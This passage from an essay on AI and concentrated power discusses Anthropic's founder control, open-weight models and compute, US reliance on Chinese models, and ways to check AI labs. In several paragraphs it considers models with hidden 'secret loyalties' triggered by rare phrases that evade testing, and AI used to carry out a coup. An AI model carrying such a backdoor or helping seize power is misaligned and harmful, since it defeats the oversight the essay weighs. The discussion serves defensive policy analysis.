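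The filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. Four of the seven founders can normally decide a vote even if every outside investor opposes them. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share's votes are split the same way as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but they can do so without giving up this control.

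The main counterweight is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds another special share and uses it to elect a majority of the board. The founders can use their share to elect only the remaining directors. Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Since a board can usually dismiss a chief executive, the trustees have more formal power over Anthropic's leaders than public shareholders do.

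It is uncertain how independent that power is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders leave. He also thinks it looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

Giving investors more votes would not necessarily make AI safer. Founders who don't have to satisfy shareholders can delay a profitable model because it seems dangerous, but they can also release it over everyone else's objections. This arrangement isn't unusual. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement is at least written down, whereas in Bittensor a few holders gained control of a network that its promoters presented as having no controlling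 party.

But neither shareholders nor trustees normally see what a few executives and engineers ask an unreleased model to do. A coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe could begin with those requests, long before anything came to a vote.

### What open weights don't redistribute

Users of open weights can keep a model regardless of what its developer or a government decides, but they don't get the computers needed to run it on a large scale. Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

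Suppose one chip can run one AI worker. A company with a million chips would have a million workers, and a newspaper with eight chips would have eight, even if both used the same model. The newspaper's AI could explain a suspicious contract as well as the company's, but it couldn't investigate 100,000 contracts at the same time or answer a million personalized messages from the company's AI to voters. If power comes from having a large and obedient workforce, much of the inequality would remain even if everyone could copy the model for free.

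A few laboratories also decide what to release, as Meta's reversals showed. They can use their strongest models internally without offering them to anyone, as OpenAI did with the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Comparisons of public models therefore show only the minimum lead that insiders have over everyone else.

Even among public models, open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, according to the British estimate. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees argued that people could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Their example, in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), is GLM-5.3, which came five months after Mythos Preview. That gap fits the British range, so the chairmen have a better case for doubting that the gap is safe than for doubting its length.

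How much a five-month lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. If some useful ability doubles every five months, the leader has twice as much of it as the follower; if it doubles every month, the leader has 32 times as much. A travel company choosing a customer-service model can accept either gap. A parliament trying to detect a plot might manage with half the plotters' capability, but it would have little hope with a thirty-second of it. Open weights therefore protect better against concentrated power while progress is fairly slow, and they may fail during a sudden acceleration, when that protection would matter most.

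### Dependence on free Chinese models

Users who stop depending on an American company may come to depend on a Chinese one. The House report, published on November 20 by the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three used Chinese open-weight models, for tasks including customer assistance, programming and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026).

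The chairmen compare this with the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned against the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen think AI models could be even harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing the model's origin.

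The comparison misses that a company running its own copy of a model can keep using it after the developer cuts off access. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb ran customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, and that an assistant built on them handled about 80,000 interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. If Beijing ordered Alibaba to cut off American customers, Airbnb's copies would keep working. A foreign company using Fable 5 in June 2026 had no such protection against an order from Washington.

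Downloading a model doesn't guarantee Airbnb access to the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. State investment funds and subsidized computing help Chinese developers charge prices that American ones struggle to match. If those prices drove competitors out of business, customers would be stuck with aging copies when the terms changed. That cutoff would be slower than the one in June, so customers would have time to prepare. They could also move to another developer's open model, although the chairmen say that replacing a model can take months.

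The chairmen are also concerned about what the models contain. A developer's choices affect how a model answers questions and carries out tasks, and a customer can't find every bias or hidden behavior by reading the weights. Running the model in an American data center keeps the customer's data away from the developer, but it doesn't remove anything the developer trained into the model. Testing the model would be more useful than checking which country its developer is from, since American models could contain secret loyalties too.

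In their first group of recommendations, the committees propose building an American alternative. Competitive American open-weight models would make it easier to leave a Chinese supplier. They would be less help to users outside both countries if the United States and China restricted their best models at the same time. Those users would benefit more from a choice of developers in several countries than from a choice of many developers in one.

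### Sharing control without sharing weights

A laboratory can keep its weights private and still give up some of its power to decide alone. Outside testing is the easiest first step, because companies already allow some of it. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised US officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Independent testers can find weaknesses the developer missed, and their findings make it harder for the developer to mislead the public.

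Testing has serious limits as a check on power, though. Testers who can't block a release can only warn about it, and a developer might use a model internally for months before testers see it. A secret loyalty that activates only after a rare phrase could go undetected through thousands of tests. Government testers also get an early look at capabilities that their own leaders might want to use. Bringing in testers from universities and other countries would reduce that danger but would also create more chances for leaks.

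A laboratory could require several people to approve any use of a model without its normal safeguards or any change to its training. Nobody should be able to erase the records. Suppose five people must approve a request that would help someone seize power, and each has a 10 percent chance of approving it. If they decide independently, all five will approve only one such request in 100,000. But if the chief executive fills the five posts with loyal friends who each have a 90 percent chance of approving it, the request will succeed 59 percent of the time.

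The main objection to divided authority is that the person it is supposed to restrain may choose the people responsible for restraining them. Formal independence can also be weaker than it looks. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Employees' loyalty to a leader may help protect a company from a bad board, but it also makes the board less reliable as a check on the leader. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same problem if the founders and staff united against it.

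**Public oversight** would give people outside the company a say backed by law. A legislature could define when officials may block or withdraw a model, require them to give reasons, and let a court review the decision quickly. That would address most of Anthropic's objections from June. But it would also strengthen the government, and a president or prime minister may be the person attempting the coup. Kulveit and colleagues add a slower risk, that people who rely on the state to protect them from AI companies become more dependent on it.

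Several countries could share the oversight instead, so that no single government controlled it. They might jointly inspect the largest laboratories or require joint approval before anyone trained a model above a certain capability. It would be difficult to get the leading countries to accept this, because the United States and China would be giving up an advantage and countries without leading laboratories have little to offer in return. If every member had a veto, one government could also hold up urgent safety work until the others gave it something it wanted.

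Limits on use would apply to the AI's customers as well as its developer. For example, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The resulting dispute showed how much a limit can hurt the company that sets it, and a customer can take the contract to another laboratory if the first one refuses. Such limits would hold better if all the leading laboratories adopted them or the law required them.

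Outsiders would still need a way to verify that users were obeying the limits. A military could use a cryptographic fingerprint to show that the model it runs is the one inspectors tested, which would prevent someone from substituting a version with a secret loyalty. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the inspectors had missed something, or how the military was using the model. A coup also consists largely of ordinary tasks. An AI asked to move troops into the capital at night may not be able to tell an exercise from a takeover, and a rule strict enough to stop every takeover would interfere with real defense. One way to reduce the problem would be to send a record of each such order to a court or legislative committee as soon as the order is given, so that someone outside the chain of command could object before the troops arrived.
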